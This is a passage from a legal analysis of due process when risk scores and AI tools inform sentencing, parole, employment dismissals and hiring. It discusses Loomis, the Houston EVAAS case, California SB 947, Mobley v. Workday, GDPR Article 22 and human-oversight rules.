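- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, had no completed validation study for Wisconsin, and needs regular monitoring and adjustment as populations change;
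- the corrections department intended the tool for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing.

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

### Can a judge consider a score without relying on it?

Chief Justice Roggensack agreed with the result but worried that her colleagues had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. In her view, a judge may consider a COMPAS score along with other factors but may not rely on it.

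That distinction is harder to apply than it sounds, because a score given little weight can still determine the outcome. Suppose a judge sends a defendant to prison whenever the reasons for doing so add up to at least 10 on a private scale. The crime and the defendant's record come to 9, and the score adds 1. The defendant goes to prison because of the score. If the other reasons had come to 12, the score would have made no difference.

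If "determinative" means the result would have been different without the score, a judge who obeys the limit can never let a score change a result, and so has no reason to look at it. If it means the score would have been enough by itself, the limit is easy to obey but protects few people, since judges nearly always have the charge and criminal record as well. The court appears to have used both meanings. It emphasized the trial judge's later statement that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, but it also approved of using scores to keep low-risk people out of prison, which makes sense only if scores sometimes change the result.

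A similar problem arises when judges may consider a score in deciding whether supervision is safe but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison. For a defendant like Loomis, these are nearly the same decision, because a judge who concludes that probation is unsafe has in practice chosen confinement.

The trial judge's statement is also weak evidence of what influenced him. He made it at a hearing on whether his own sentence should stand, and people are often unaware of what has influenced them. A judge could provide better evidence by writing down a provisional sentence before seeing the score, so that anyone could compare it with the final one.

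Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants who scored just below the cutoff in Virginia's sentencing tool were less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, which suggests that scores change some decisions. Virginia's judges did not receive the Loomis warnings, so the finding does not show that the warnings fail.

The warnings may accomplish little, however. A judge who learns that a score may overstate the risk of minority defendants still does not know how far to discount it. Justice Abrahamson, who joined the majority opinion, would have required judges to discuss the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that her court had not understood COMPAS. Lawyers at the oral argument could answer few questions about how it worked, and the court had refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe. Freeman (2016) argues in *Algorithmic Injustice*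 that the court failed to protect defendants' due process rights.

I think the limit still has some force, because it requires a judge to give reasons apart from the score. An appellate court can check whether those reasons exist and have support in the record, though it cannot easily check whether they were the judge's real reasons.

### Group rates and individual people

Loomis's demand for an individualized sentence reflects a wider objection to risk scores. A 60% rate of new arrests among people with a certain record describes the group, but the court has to decide about one person. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision would score medium or high for violence even if they had never committed a violent offense.

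The usual reply is that people also generalize when they make predictions. A judge who expects an unemployed 20-year-old to get into trouble again is relying on beliefs about other unemployed 20-year-olds, usually without knowing how often those beliefs hold true. The Wisconsin justices made a related point when they warned against conclusions about human nature that merely seem correct at the moment. A judge who uses intuition instead of a score still generalizes, and the generalization is harder to test.

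This reply is persuasive about prediction, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Suppose 60 of 100 people with the same score are arrested again. Of the 20 who have steady jobs, 6 are arrested (30%), compared with 54 of the other 80 (67.5%). All three rates are correct, but a defendant with a job has good reason to object if the court uses only the 60% rate for the whole group. An individualized decision in this sense can still use group data, but the court must hear relevant facts that the score leaves out and be willing to change its decision because of them.

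The objection is much stronger when the question is what someone has already done. If 60% of the people on a street took part in a riot, that would not justify convicting someone merely for being there. The state has to prove that this person took part. Bail and parole decisions are partly about the future, so they unavoidably involve probabilities. A judge at sentencing must also decide what punishment a past crime deserves, and a forecast has no bearing on that.

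### Supervision and parole

Due process generally requires less when a prisoner asks for parole than when the state wants to send a parolee back to prison. In Greenholtz v. Inmates of the Nebraska Penal and Correctional Complex (1979), the Supreme Court held that a parole board did enough by giving prisoners a chance to be heard and telling those it turned down why they fell short. Revoking parole takes away liberty a person already has, so Morrissey v. Brewer (1972) requires written notice, disclosure of the evidence, a hearing before a neutral body and written reasons.

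An official can formally satisfy the duty to give reasons by citing a "high risk" score, but the score doesn't show the prisoner which facts mattered or what he or she could do differently. Northpointe's own guide says that COMPAS risk scores rest largely on criminal history, which no one can change, so a prisoner who completes a treatment program may see little improvement in the score.

A Kansas case shows what a person on probation can gain from seeing the full assessment. John Keith Walls pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and state guidelines called for probation. An assessment called the LSI-R rated him high risk. Kansas law allowed judges to place people in the community corrections program only if the LSI-R rated them moderate risk or higher. Walls argued that the rating did not fit his record, which included no violence. His lawyer asked for the questions, answers and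 points, but the court provided only a cover page with totals for general topics.

In *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated Walls's sentence. It held that withholding the assessment violated both a state statute and due process, because Walls could not challenge information that the trial court had to rely on. The appeals court's order excluded proprietary material, which Walls had not requested. The opinion is unpublished, which limits its value as precedent.

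| Case | Tool | What the defendant could see | What remained closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis | COMPAS, at sentencing | Scores, questions and answers | Weights and formula |
| Walls | LSI-R, for probation | Questions, answers and points | Proprietary material |
| Pickett | TrueAllele, for DNA | Source code, under a protective order | Nothing he had shown a need for |
| Arteaga | Facial recognition | All 13 items requested, including source code | Nothing he had requested |
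| Miles | Facial recognition | The tool's identity and how police used it | Source code, unless he shows a need |

Wisconsin and New Jersey differ partly because the two cases were at different stages. Pickett wanted the code for a hearing on whether TrueAllele was reliable enough to use as evidence. The rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin, so Loomis had no such hearing. Courts can therefore scrutinize a tool less when it helps decide how long someone spends in prison than when it helps prove guilt.

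Trade secrecy alone does not justify that difference. A protective order could have let an expert for Loomis examine COMPAS without revealing its formula to competitors. The Wisconsin court warned judges about the secrecy but left it in place. Walls had an especially strong claim to see his assessment because the law made the score a condition of stricter supervision, rather than just one factor for the judge to consider.

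### Statutes and court policies

Virginia law requires the judicial officer or other responsible person to make each decision from pretrial detention through prosecution, sentencing, parole and rehabilitation. HB 1642, which took effect on July 1, 2025, added this requirement to the Code of Virginia (2025). The new section also forbids any such decision without a human's involvement, and defendants may challenge an AI tool's recommendation in any way the law already permits. The section was still in the code in June 2026.

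Legislators considered stronger wording. According to VPAP (2025), which tracks Virginia politics, the version that passed the House would have barred officials from using an AI recommendation as the sole basis for a decision. An early text from the Virginia General Assembly defined human oversight as review and approval by a qualified person. The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025) reports that the governor returned the bill, recommending that it require human oversight. The final law contains neither the "sole basis" rule nor the definition.

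A judge who adopted every recommendation without looking at anything else would have violated the House version. Under the final law, the state could argue that a human was involved because the judge made the decision. The law creates no new right to see a score or its inputs, so a defendant who wants to challenge a score must find that right in other law. It also does not mention arrests or police investigations, the stage at which facial recognition led to Arteaga and Miles.

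Virginia's law may be too strict in one respect. Its wording seems to prohibit an automatic release program like Kentucky's unless a person makes each decision, even though such a program cannot detain anyone.

Article 11 of the European Union's Law Enforcement Directive, adopted in 2016, requires member states to prohibit police and criminal justice authorities from making decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. National or EU law may authorize exceptions, but it must provide safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention. The directive also prohibits profiling that discriminates against people based on sensitive data such as ethnicity or health.

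The EU's AI Act goes further and, since February 2025, has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime. Police could not, for example, use an AI system to label someone a likely burglar because of their address, debts and nationality. The ban does not cover systems that help a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

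A bail tool is a less obvious case because the judge has a police account of a specific offense as well as the score, so the prediction would probably not rest solely on profiling. The tool would more likely fall into the act's high-risk category, which requires human oversight. A points table that a clerk can complete by hand, like the PSA's, may not count as an AI system. Both European rules depend heavily on the word "solely", which raises much the same difficulty as "determinative" does in Wisconsin.

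Courts have also begun to regulate their own use of generative AI. The Illinois Supreme Court adopted a policy, effective January 2025, that permits judges and lawyers to use it and leaves judges responsible for their decisions. Later that year, California adopted a rule requiring any court that allows generative AI to have a policy on it. The rule covers use by court staff and by judges for tasks other than deciding cases. A separate advisory standard covers judges' use of generative AI when they decide cases.

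Loomis, Salerno and Morrissey all depend on written or stated reasons to show how an official reached a decision. Language models create a problem that risk scores did not, because they can produce plausible reasons for almost any criminal sentence in a few seconds. If a judge decides first and has a model draft the explanation afterward, an appellate court may review reasons that played no part in the decision.

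## What does due process require when a model helps decide who is hired or fired?

In the United States, due process binds only government. If a public school teacher and a packer in a private warehouse both face dismissal because of a score, only the teacher is likely to have a constitutional right to a hearing first. A private employer can usually dismiss someone for any reason or none, unless a contract or a statute, such as a discrimination law, prevents it.

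### A public employee's right to respond

The basic rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985). The Cleveland school board hired James Loudermill as a security guard in 1979, after he wrote on his application that he had no felony convictions. Eleven months later the board found a 1968 conviction for grand larceny and dismissed him for dishonesty, without giving him a chance to respond. Loudermill said he had thought the crime was a misdemeanor, which was plausible because he had received only a fine and a suspended sentence.

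Ohio law allowed the board to dismiss employees like Loudermill only for cause, and this gave him a property interest in his job. The Court held that before dismissal, such an employee must receive notice of the charges, an explanation of the employer's evidence, and an opportunity to give their side. A short meeting or an exchange of letters can be enough if a full hearing follows. The state may decide whether to give employees this job security, but once it does, it cannot deny them a fair procedure before they lose it.

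The justices used the Mathews factors to weigh the burden of this step. They thought it would cause little delay, and the employer would still benefit from the employee's work in the meantime. If the employee seemed dangerous, the employer could suspend them with pay.

A second employee in the case, a bus mechanic named Richard Donnelly, lost his job after failing an eye examination that concerned driving buses, not repairing them. A civil service commission later reinstated him without back pay. His situation resembles that of a worker whose score is calculated correctly but measures the wrong thing. Rechecking the result would not have helped Donnelly, because he needed someone to hear why the test did not fit his job.

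Two justices wanted more protection when the facts are in dispute. Justice Marshall would have let employees cross-examine witnesses before their wages stopped, because a later hearing can take months. Justice Brennan wrote that just a chance to argue may not be enough when, for example, the employer's records are wrong. Employees who dispute a score often face that problem, and they may not be able to see the records.

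### The Houston teachers' case

Teachers in Houston had a right to a hearing but could not use it to check the main evidence against them. Their union sued the school district in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, according to Education Week (2017). The district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the test score growth of each teacher's students with the state average, then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Teachers with an index below −2 on this calculation received the lowest of five ratings.

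Suppose a teacher's students fall 6 points short of average growth. If the standard error is 3.0, the index is −2.00 and the teacher gets the second-lowest rating. If the standard error is 2.9, the index is −2.07 and the teacher gets the lowest rating. The standard error usually shrinks as the number of students grows, so a teacher with more students could get a worse rating for the same shortfall.

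The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes the school district's 2012 policy, which made low scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract. The school district also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, but only about 20% to 25% of those teachers left in each of three school years.

Under Texas law, a teacher facing dismissal could bring a representative, question witnesses and present evidence. But SAS kept its equations and code secret, even from the district, and the district did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having more access than any teacher. Even a teacher who found a mistake might not get it corrected. The district said that changing one teacher's information would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district,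 which could change everyone else's scores.

The judge relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests. They could not have their samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court ruled that due process entitled the controllers to test the evidence themselves, and a general description of the laboratory's methods was not enough. The Houston judge thought the teachers had a stronger argument, because experts disagreed about whether EVAAS measured good teaching at all.

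The district replied that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had accepted a similar argument about the COMPAS score in Loomis's sentencing. But the Houston judge did not believe that hearing officers could freely disregard a score the district used to define ineffective teachers.

His ruling was narrower than some accounts suggest. He refused to dismiss the teachers' procedural claim, but he did not finally decide whether the district had violated the Constitution. He also rejected their claim that the scores were too flawed to use at all, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". Under his reasoning, a public employer may use a fairly weak model, but it may not dismiss employees based on scores they have no meaningful way to check.

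The judge wrote that the proper remedy would be to overturn the policy and leave SAS's trade secrets alone. In cases involving forensic software, New Jersey's courts instead let defendants examine the code under a protective order. A defendant needs the code because the prosecution intends to use the software's results as evidence, but a school district can stop using a score it cannot explain.

The parties settled later in 2017, so no appeals court reviewed the court's reasoning. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement in practice ended the use of such scores to dismiss Houston teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

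### What California gives employees instead of a hearing

A private employee cannot bring the due process claim that the Houston teachers brought. A union contract may require just cause for dismissal and let an arbitrator review the evidence, but most private employees in the United States have no union. SB 947 gives California employees some procedural rights by statute, whether they work for a company or a public body.

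Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) reports that California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. In 2026 he signed SB 947, a narrower bill that takes effect in July 2027.

SB 947 covers software that uses statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces human judgment. Employers may not rely solely on such a system, and a human reviewer must corroborate a decision based primarily on one. The reviewer may use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, examples of the employee's work and interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

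An employer that relied primarily on a system must give the employee a separate written notice along with the decision. The notice must disclose that the employer relied on the system, confirm that a human reviewed and corroborated the output, name someone to contact, and state that the employer may not retaliate. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their data that the system used.

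The law never defines "primarily". Suppose a supervisor gives 40% of the weight to a productivity score, 30% to late arrivals and 30% to a customer's complaint. The score is the most important factor, but it counts for less than the other two together. The employer could argue that it did not rely primarily on the score and so did not have to give the employee a review or a notice.

The law makes that argument harder by shifting the burden of proof. In an enforcement case, once the evidence shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. At one point, the burden-shifting clause refers to "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions instead of dismissals. This wording is probably left over from earlier drafts, which also covered the deactivation of gig workers' accounts, but an employer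 might try to exploit it.

### One dismissal under SB 947

Suppose a packer must pack 100 boxes an hour. She packs 102, but her faulty scanner misses one box in five, so the software records about 82. After three weeks, it recommends dismissing her.

The employer might first claim that the law does not apply. The law excludes calculators and databases, and a program that only counts boxes resembles them. Software that analyzes a worker's rate and recommends dismissal fits the law's definition much better. If the law applies, a supervisor cannot simply let the recommendation take effect.

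The employer might admit relying primarily on the recommendation and ask a human resources employee to corroborate it. If the reviewer checks only the scanner's log, the figure of 82 will appear correct. SB 947 seems to allow such a check, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the output. A reviewer who counted the packed boxes would discover the error, and the employer could no longer use the recommendation.

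If the reviewer misses the error, the packer receives the notice when she learns she has been dismissed. She asks for a description of her data, sees the figure of 82, and realizes the scanner was faulty. A Loudermill hearing would have let her explain this before the dismissal. SB 947 requires a person to review the score before the dismissal but does not require the reviewer to speak to her.

She can complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. But if the employer carried out the review and sent the notice, it may have complied with SB 947 even though it dismissed her by mistake. The law does not expressly require the employer to give her job back if she proves the scanner was broken.

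### Too much procedure or too little?

An article for employers in the National Law Review warns of significant new procedures and exposure to litigation. The law could cover attendance trackers and customer ratings as well as AI, so a company may have to examine many ordinary programs, train its managers and prepare notices. Because the meaning of "primarily" is uncertain, a cautious company will also bear the cost of reviewing decisions that the law may not cover.

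The review need not be expensive. If it takes an hour and costs $50, and replacing a worker costs $5,000, it pays for itself if one in every 100 reviews prevents a mistaken dismissal. Delay is a stronger objection when an employee is disrupting others or may be stealing, though the employer can suspend the employee during the investigation. A few days' delay costs the company very little when the employee is a slow packer who is still packing boxes.

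Another National Law Review article objects that the law gives workers too little, since they cannot sue under it for lost wages or emotional distress. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Workers may be able to seek penalties on the state's behalf under California's Private Attorneys General Act, but that would not compensate them for the lost job.

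The law will deter few employers unless the state actively enforces it. Suppose a company makes 1,000 dismissals a year based on scores and saves $50,000 by skipping every review. At $500 each, the penalties would exceed the savings only if the authorities penalized more than 100 of those dismissals. The real risk is higher, because officials can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, and a company that skips the notice as well may commit a second violation.

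Earlier drafts of SB 947 would have given workers more power by letting them bring private lawsuits and get a copy of the last 12 months of data. A federal proposal, the No Robot Bosses Act, would let workers recover actual damages or up to $20,000 per violation, and up to $40,000 if the violation is willful or repeated, but it has little chance of passing soon.

I find the workers' objection more persuasive. Employers' main costs come from the law's broad scope and vague wording, and lawmakers could fix both without weakening remedies. A worker who lost months of wages because of a broken scanner gains little from a $500 penalty against the company.

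### Other approaches in Colorado, Connecticut and Europe

SB 947 concentrates on individual decisions. In March 2026, HR Dive (2026) described a Colorado law, then due to take effect at the end of June, that would require employers to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI systems. This duty can help people who never learn that a model assessed them, because the employer must look for problems across all its decisions. It would do little for the packer with the faulty scanner, whose problem is an error, not discrimination. Colorado lawmakers returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 26-189, so the earlier description is not a reliable guide to employers' current duties there.

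Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims since October 1, 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. But the rule does not by itself give a worker a hearing or an explanation.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, is much closer to Loudermill. It protects people who find work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers, including many who are self-employed. A human must make any decision to suspend or terminate their accounts. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

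| | Loudermill | SB 947 | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Public employees with a property interest in their jobs | Employees in California, with some exceptions | People who work through digital platforms in the EU |
| Before dismissal | Notice, the employer's evidence and a chance to respond | Human corroboration, if the employer relied primarily on a system | A decision by a human |
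| When the worker learns why | Before the dismissal | With the dismissal | By the day it takes effect |
| Afterward | A fuller hearing | A description of the worker's data, on request | Review on request, then correction or compensation |

Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Workers generally cannot sue a private company directly under a directive, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline may have to wait for national legislation or rely on other rights.

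Under SB 947, a reviewer can check a decision without hearing from the employee, while the directive requires a platform to answer a worker who objects. With a similar right, the packer could report the broken scanner and get a reply within two weeks. But the directive would not cover her, because she works in a warehouse, not through a platform.

### Discrimination law and Mobley v. Workday

SB 947's rules on human review and notice do not apply to hiring, so an applicant who suspects that a model's result was unfair usually has to rely on discrimination law. Under the theory of disparate impact, a neutral practice may be unlawful if it puts one group at a disproportionate disadvantage, even if the company did not intend to discriminate.

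Suppose a model advances 300 of 1,000 male applicants and 200 of 1,000 female applicants. Women advance at two-thirds the rate of men, below the four-fifths threshold that federal guidelines use to flag possible disparate impact. Even a perfectly calibrated model can have such an impact. The employer can defend the model by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but applicants can still win if they identify an equally effective alternative that disadvantages women less.

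The most important test of this theory for hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, claims that companies using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday denies that its products discriminate and says that its customers control their own hiring.

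Discrimination law mainly applies to employers, so Mobley needed a legal basis for holding Workday, a software company, responsible. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let him proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* explains that Mobley alleged employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interviews. A spreadsheet company would not be an agent merely because an employer used its product to sort applicants, since the company takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

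Under this theory, liability depends on what the software does. If a model rejects applicants before anyone reads their applications, its vendor is helping to make hiring decisions, even if the contract calls the product a recommendation tool. The employer does not escape liability by delegating the task, so both may be liable. Workday has an incentive to emphasize human control, because it looks less like its customers' agent when they make more of the decisions themselves.

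Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on disparate impact. In March 2026 she ruled that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal law against age discrimination. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled that they cannot, so her decision may not survive an appeal. On June 22 she let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

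The parties are now disputing whether applicants can sue together. Lin gave preliminary approval in May 2025 for people over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Other applicants have asked to represent a class that could include millions of people. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), Workday asked Lin on November 10, 2026 to reject the proposed class and break up the age group. It argues that employers configure the software differently and make their own decisions, and that nobody has shown that its tools evaluated most of the applications. Lin plans a March 2027 hearing on the proposed class.

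Workday's argument has some merit. If one employer interviews everyone with a middling grade and another rejects them, the same model could affect the same group differently at each company. But if the model consistently gives older applicants lower grades than equally qualified younger ones, the older applicants share a problem even when employers use different thresholds. The court will therefore have to distinguish the model's grading from each employer's use of the grades.

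The applicants' statistics need the same care. In *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, a lawyer describes the applicants' evidence that rejection rates for Black applicants were more than 18 standard deviations from the expected rates. Standard deviations show how unlikely a gap would be by chance, not how large it is. In the example of men and women above, the gap of 10 percentage points is about 5 standard deviations. A gap of 1 point around the same average would also be about 5 standard deviations if there were 100,000 men and 100,000 women. To know how much harm the software may have caused, the court needs the rejection rates themselves, for applicants with similar qualifications.

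No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. The rulings so far mean that the applicants' claims are plausible enough to continue.

Private lawsuits matter more because federal agencies have pulled back. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Applicants can still sue, but they have to pay for lawyers and experts or find a firm willing to take the risk.

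### Why applicants have less protection than employees

Timing also mattered in Loudermill's case. The school board argued that he had no right to the job because it would not have hired him if it had known about his conviction. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, partly because the board had in fact hired him. If the board had discovered the conviction a year earlier and turned down his application, he would ordinarily have had no property interest in the job, and so no constitutional right to explain his mistake.

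Practical reasons support treating applicants differently from employees. Losing a job usually does more harm than failing to get one, and an employer has many more applicants to reject than employees to dismiss. If 200 people apply for one position, giving each rejected applicant 10 minutes to respond would take about 33 hours, compared with 10 minutes for one employee facing dismissal.

Applicants also have much less information than the packer, who knows roughly how many boxes she packed. They rarely know how the other candidates compared or why the employer rejected them, and they may not even know that the employer used a model. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* cites experts who think this may explain why so few applicants have sued over such tools.

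New York City requires employers to arrange bias audits of some hiring tools and to notify candidates who live in the city. Audits can reveal problems that no single applicant could see, but they can also miss some. Suppose a tool advances 30% of men and 10% of women for engineering jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. If 100 men and 100 women apply for each kind of job, the tool advances 20% of each sex overall, and an audit of the combined results would find no disparity.

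The case for giving applicants so little procedure also depends on their having other chances. If one manager misreads a résumé, the applicant can apply elsewhere and meet a different manager, but if many employers use the same model, it could misread the résumé in the same way at each company. Mobley says something like this happened to him, though Workday's argument about different configurations, if correct, would make it less likely.

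A full hearing for every applicant would be too expensive, but applicants could receive the information a model used about them and a chance to correct it. Federal law already requires an employer that plans to reject someone because of a background report to provide a copy first, so that the applicant can dispute any errors. A pending California lawsuit, mentioned by HR Dive, accuses Eightfold AI of collecting information about applicants without their knowledge and ranking them by "likelihood of success". If courts treat such rankings as background reports, applicants would gain a right to see and dispute them before the employer makes a final decision.

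## How much human involvement does the law require, and does it protect people?

Lawmakers who do not want to require a hearing for everyone often require a human to take part in the decision instead. This protects people only if the human can recognize a bad recommendation and is free to reject it. Laws in Europe, Britain and California set different minimums for human involvement, and experiments give reason to doubt that reviewers can do what those laws require.

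### "Based solely" in Article 22

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, as losing a job would. An organization may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

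Under guidelines that EU privacy regulators revised in 2018, a company can't avoid these duties by paying someone to click "approve", although the word "solely", read literally, would allow that. The reviewer should consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

Serious human review can leave a worker with fewer rights under Article 22 of the GDPR. Suppose one warehouse dismisses packers automatically, while another has a supervisor study each case first. Article 22 requires the first warehouse to let a packer contest her dismissal, but it does not apply to the second. A packer at the second warehouse keeps other GDPR rights, such as seeing and correcting her data, but if the supervisor makes a mistake, she may have a weaker claim than a packer who was dismissed automatically.

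### When a score is already a decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for two organizations to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them. A bank had refused a loan to a woman with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the woman could not have required an explanation from either organization, because the bank did not know the formula and the agency would have had no duty to explain it.

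The court did not define "strongly". The German court that referred the case had said that a low score led to refusal almost every time, but that does not prove that lenders relied on the score. Dane County's judges usually agreed with the PSA even when they had not seen it. A bank that turns down 95 of 100 people with low scores might have turned down 60 of them anyway because of their income, so the score would account for only 35 refusals. A regulator would need to know what the bank would have decided without the score, and few organizations collect that information.

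The reasoning could extend to hiring. If employers reject nearly every applicant who scores below a vendor's cutoff, the vendor may be making decisions under Article 22, even though each employer is free to ignore the score.

In February 2025 the same court held that a person can demand an understandable account of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision about them. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result, for example that two more years at the same address would have led to approval. If the credit agency believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs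 the customer's interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

This kind of explanation would have helped the Houston teachers, who could not reproduce their scores. But the GDPR guarantees it only for decisions covered by Article 22, which gives companies another reason to say that a human decided.

### Will Article 22 change?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of changes to digital law. The new version would, among other things, let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's data protection bodies wanted the change clarified, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

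National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem less interested in the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text appeared to drop the new structure for Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* does not mention Article 22 in its list of the position's main changes to the GDPR.

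The original article therefore remains in force. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will start once its members agree on their own position. The Commission's version could return in those talks.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether Uber's human reviewers did enough to satisfy the law. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after accusing them of fraud. It said its software flagged suspicious trips, specialists on its risk team investigated them, and at least two specialists had to agree before closing an account. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

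The appeals court held that the decisions were solely automated because Uber had not shown that the human role was much more than symbolic. Nobody at Uber had discussed the accusations with the drivers in person before closing their accounts, and the company had offered little evidence of what its reviewers knew or were qualified to judge.

In a companion case, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to give drivers information about the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles it used in automated decisions. Drivers who know about these scores can at least ask what raised them.

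The Uber ruling is important because the company had what looked like a strong safeguard, a requirement that two trained employees agree. But both employees may look at the same flagged trips and make the same mistake, and the file might not include a driver's innocent explanation, such as a passenger who kept canceling. The Dutch court treated the lack of a conversation with the driver as evidence against Uber. This came close to the rule in Loudermill that a public employee must have a chance to respond before dismissal. However, the ruling concerned only what Uber had proved in that case, and courts in other countries need not follow it.

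### Definitions in Britain and California

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers may specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so they could tighten or loosen the test without a new act.

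The act is clearer than the GDPR about the human's role but more permissive about decisions made without human involvement. An organization may automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

California's privacy agency has written the most specific definition. Argento (2025), in *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations On Automated Decisionmaking Create New Compliance Challenges*, explains that human involvement counts only if the decision maker:

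- knows how to interpret the system's output;
- analyzes the output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, but companies that already use such systems have another year to meet the requirements for those systems. The regulations apply mainly to for-profit businesses with annual revenue above $26.6 million or large volumes of personal data. They cover hiring, pay, work assignments, promotion and dismissal. Even a rule that rejects applicants without a certain certificate may count as automated decision-making.

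An employer that uses a system without adequate human involvement must assess the risks, notify people before using the system and give them access to information about it. The employer must also let people opt out, with large exceptions. It can refuse an opt-out from automated hiring if the system works as intended and does not discriminate. For dismissals, it can offer an appeal to a human reviewer who meets the same three conditions instead of an opt-out.

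An employer with adequate human involvement avoids all of these duties. Argento advises employers to compare the cost of real review with the cost of compliance, and notes that review may be impractical when software ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs. At five minutes each, reviewing 3,000 applications would take 250 hours. A manager who spent an hour on each of 12 employees would finish in less than two working days. The definition is therefore likely to lead to more human review of dismissals than of job applications. A worker whose manager does the review loses the notice and appeal under these regulations, although SB 947 will require a notice in some of the same cases.

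### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies whether or not a human makes the final decision. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under the article, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence points to a different decision. A separate article requires organizations that use these systems to give overseers training, authority and support.

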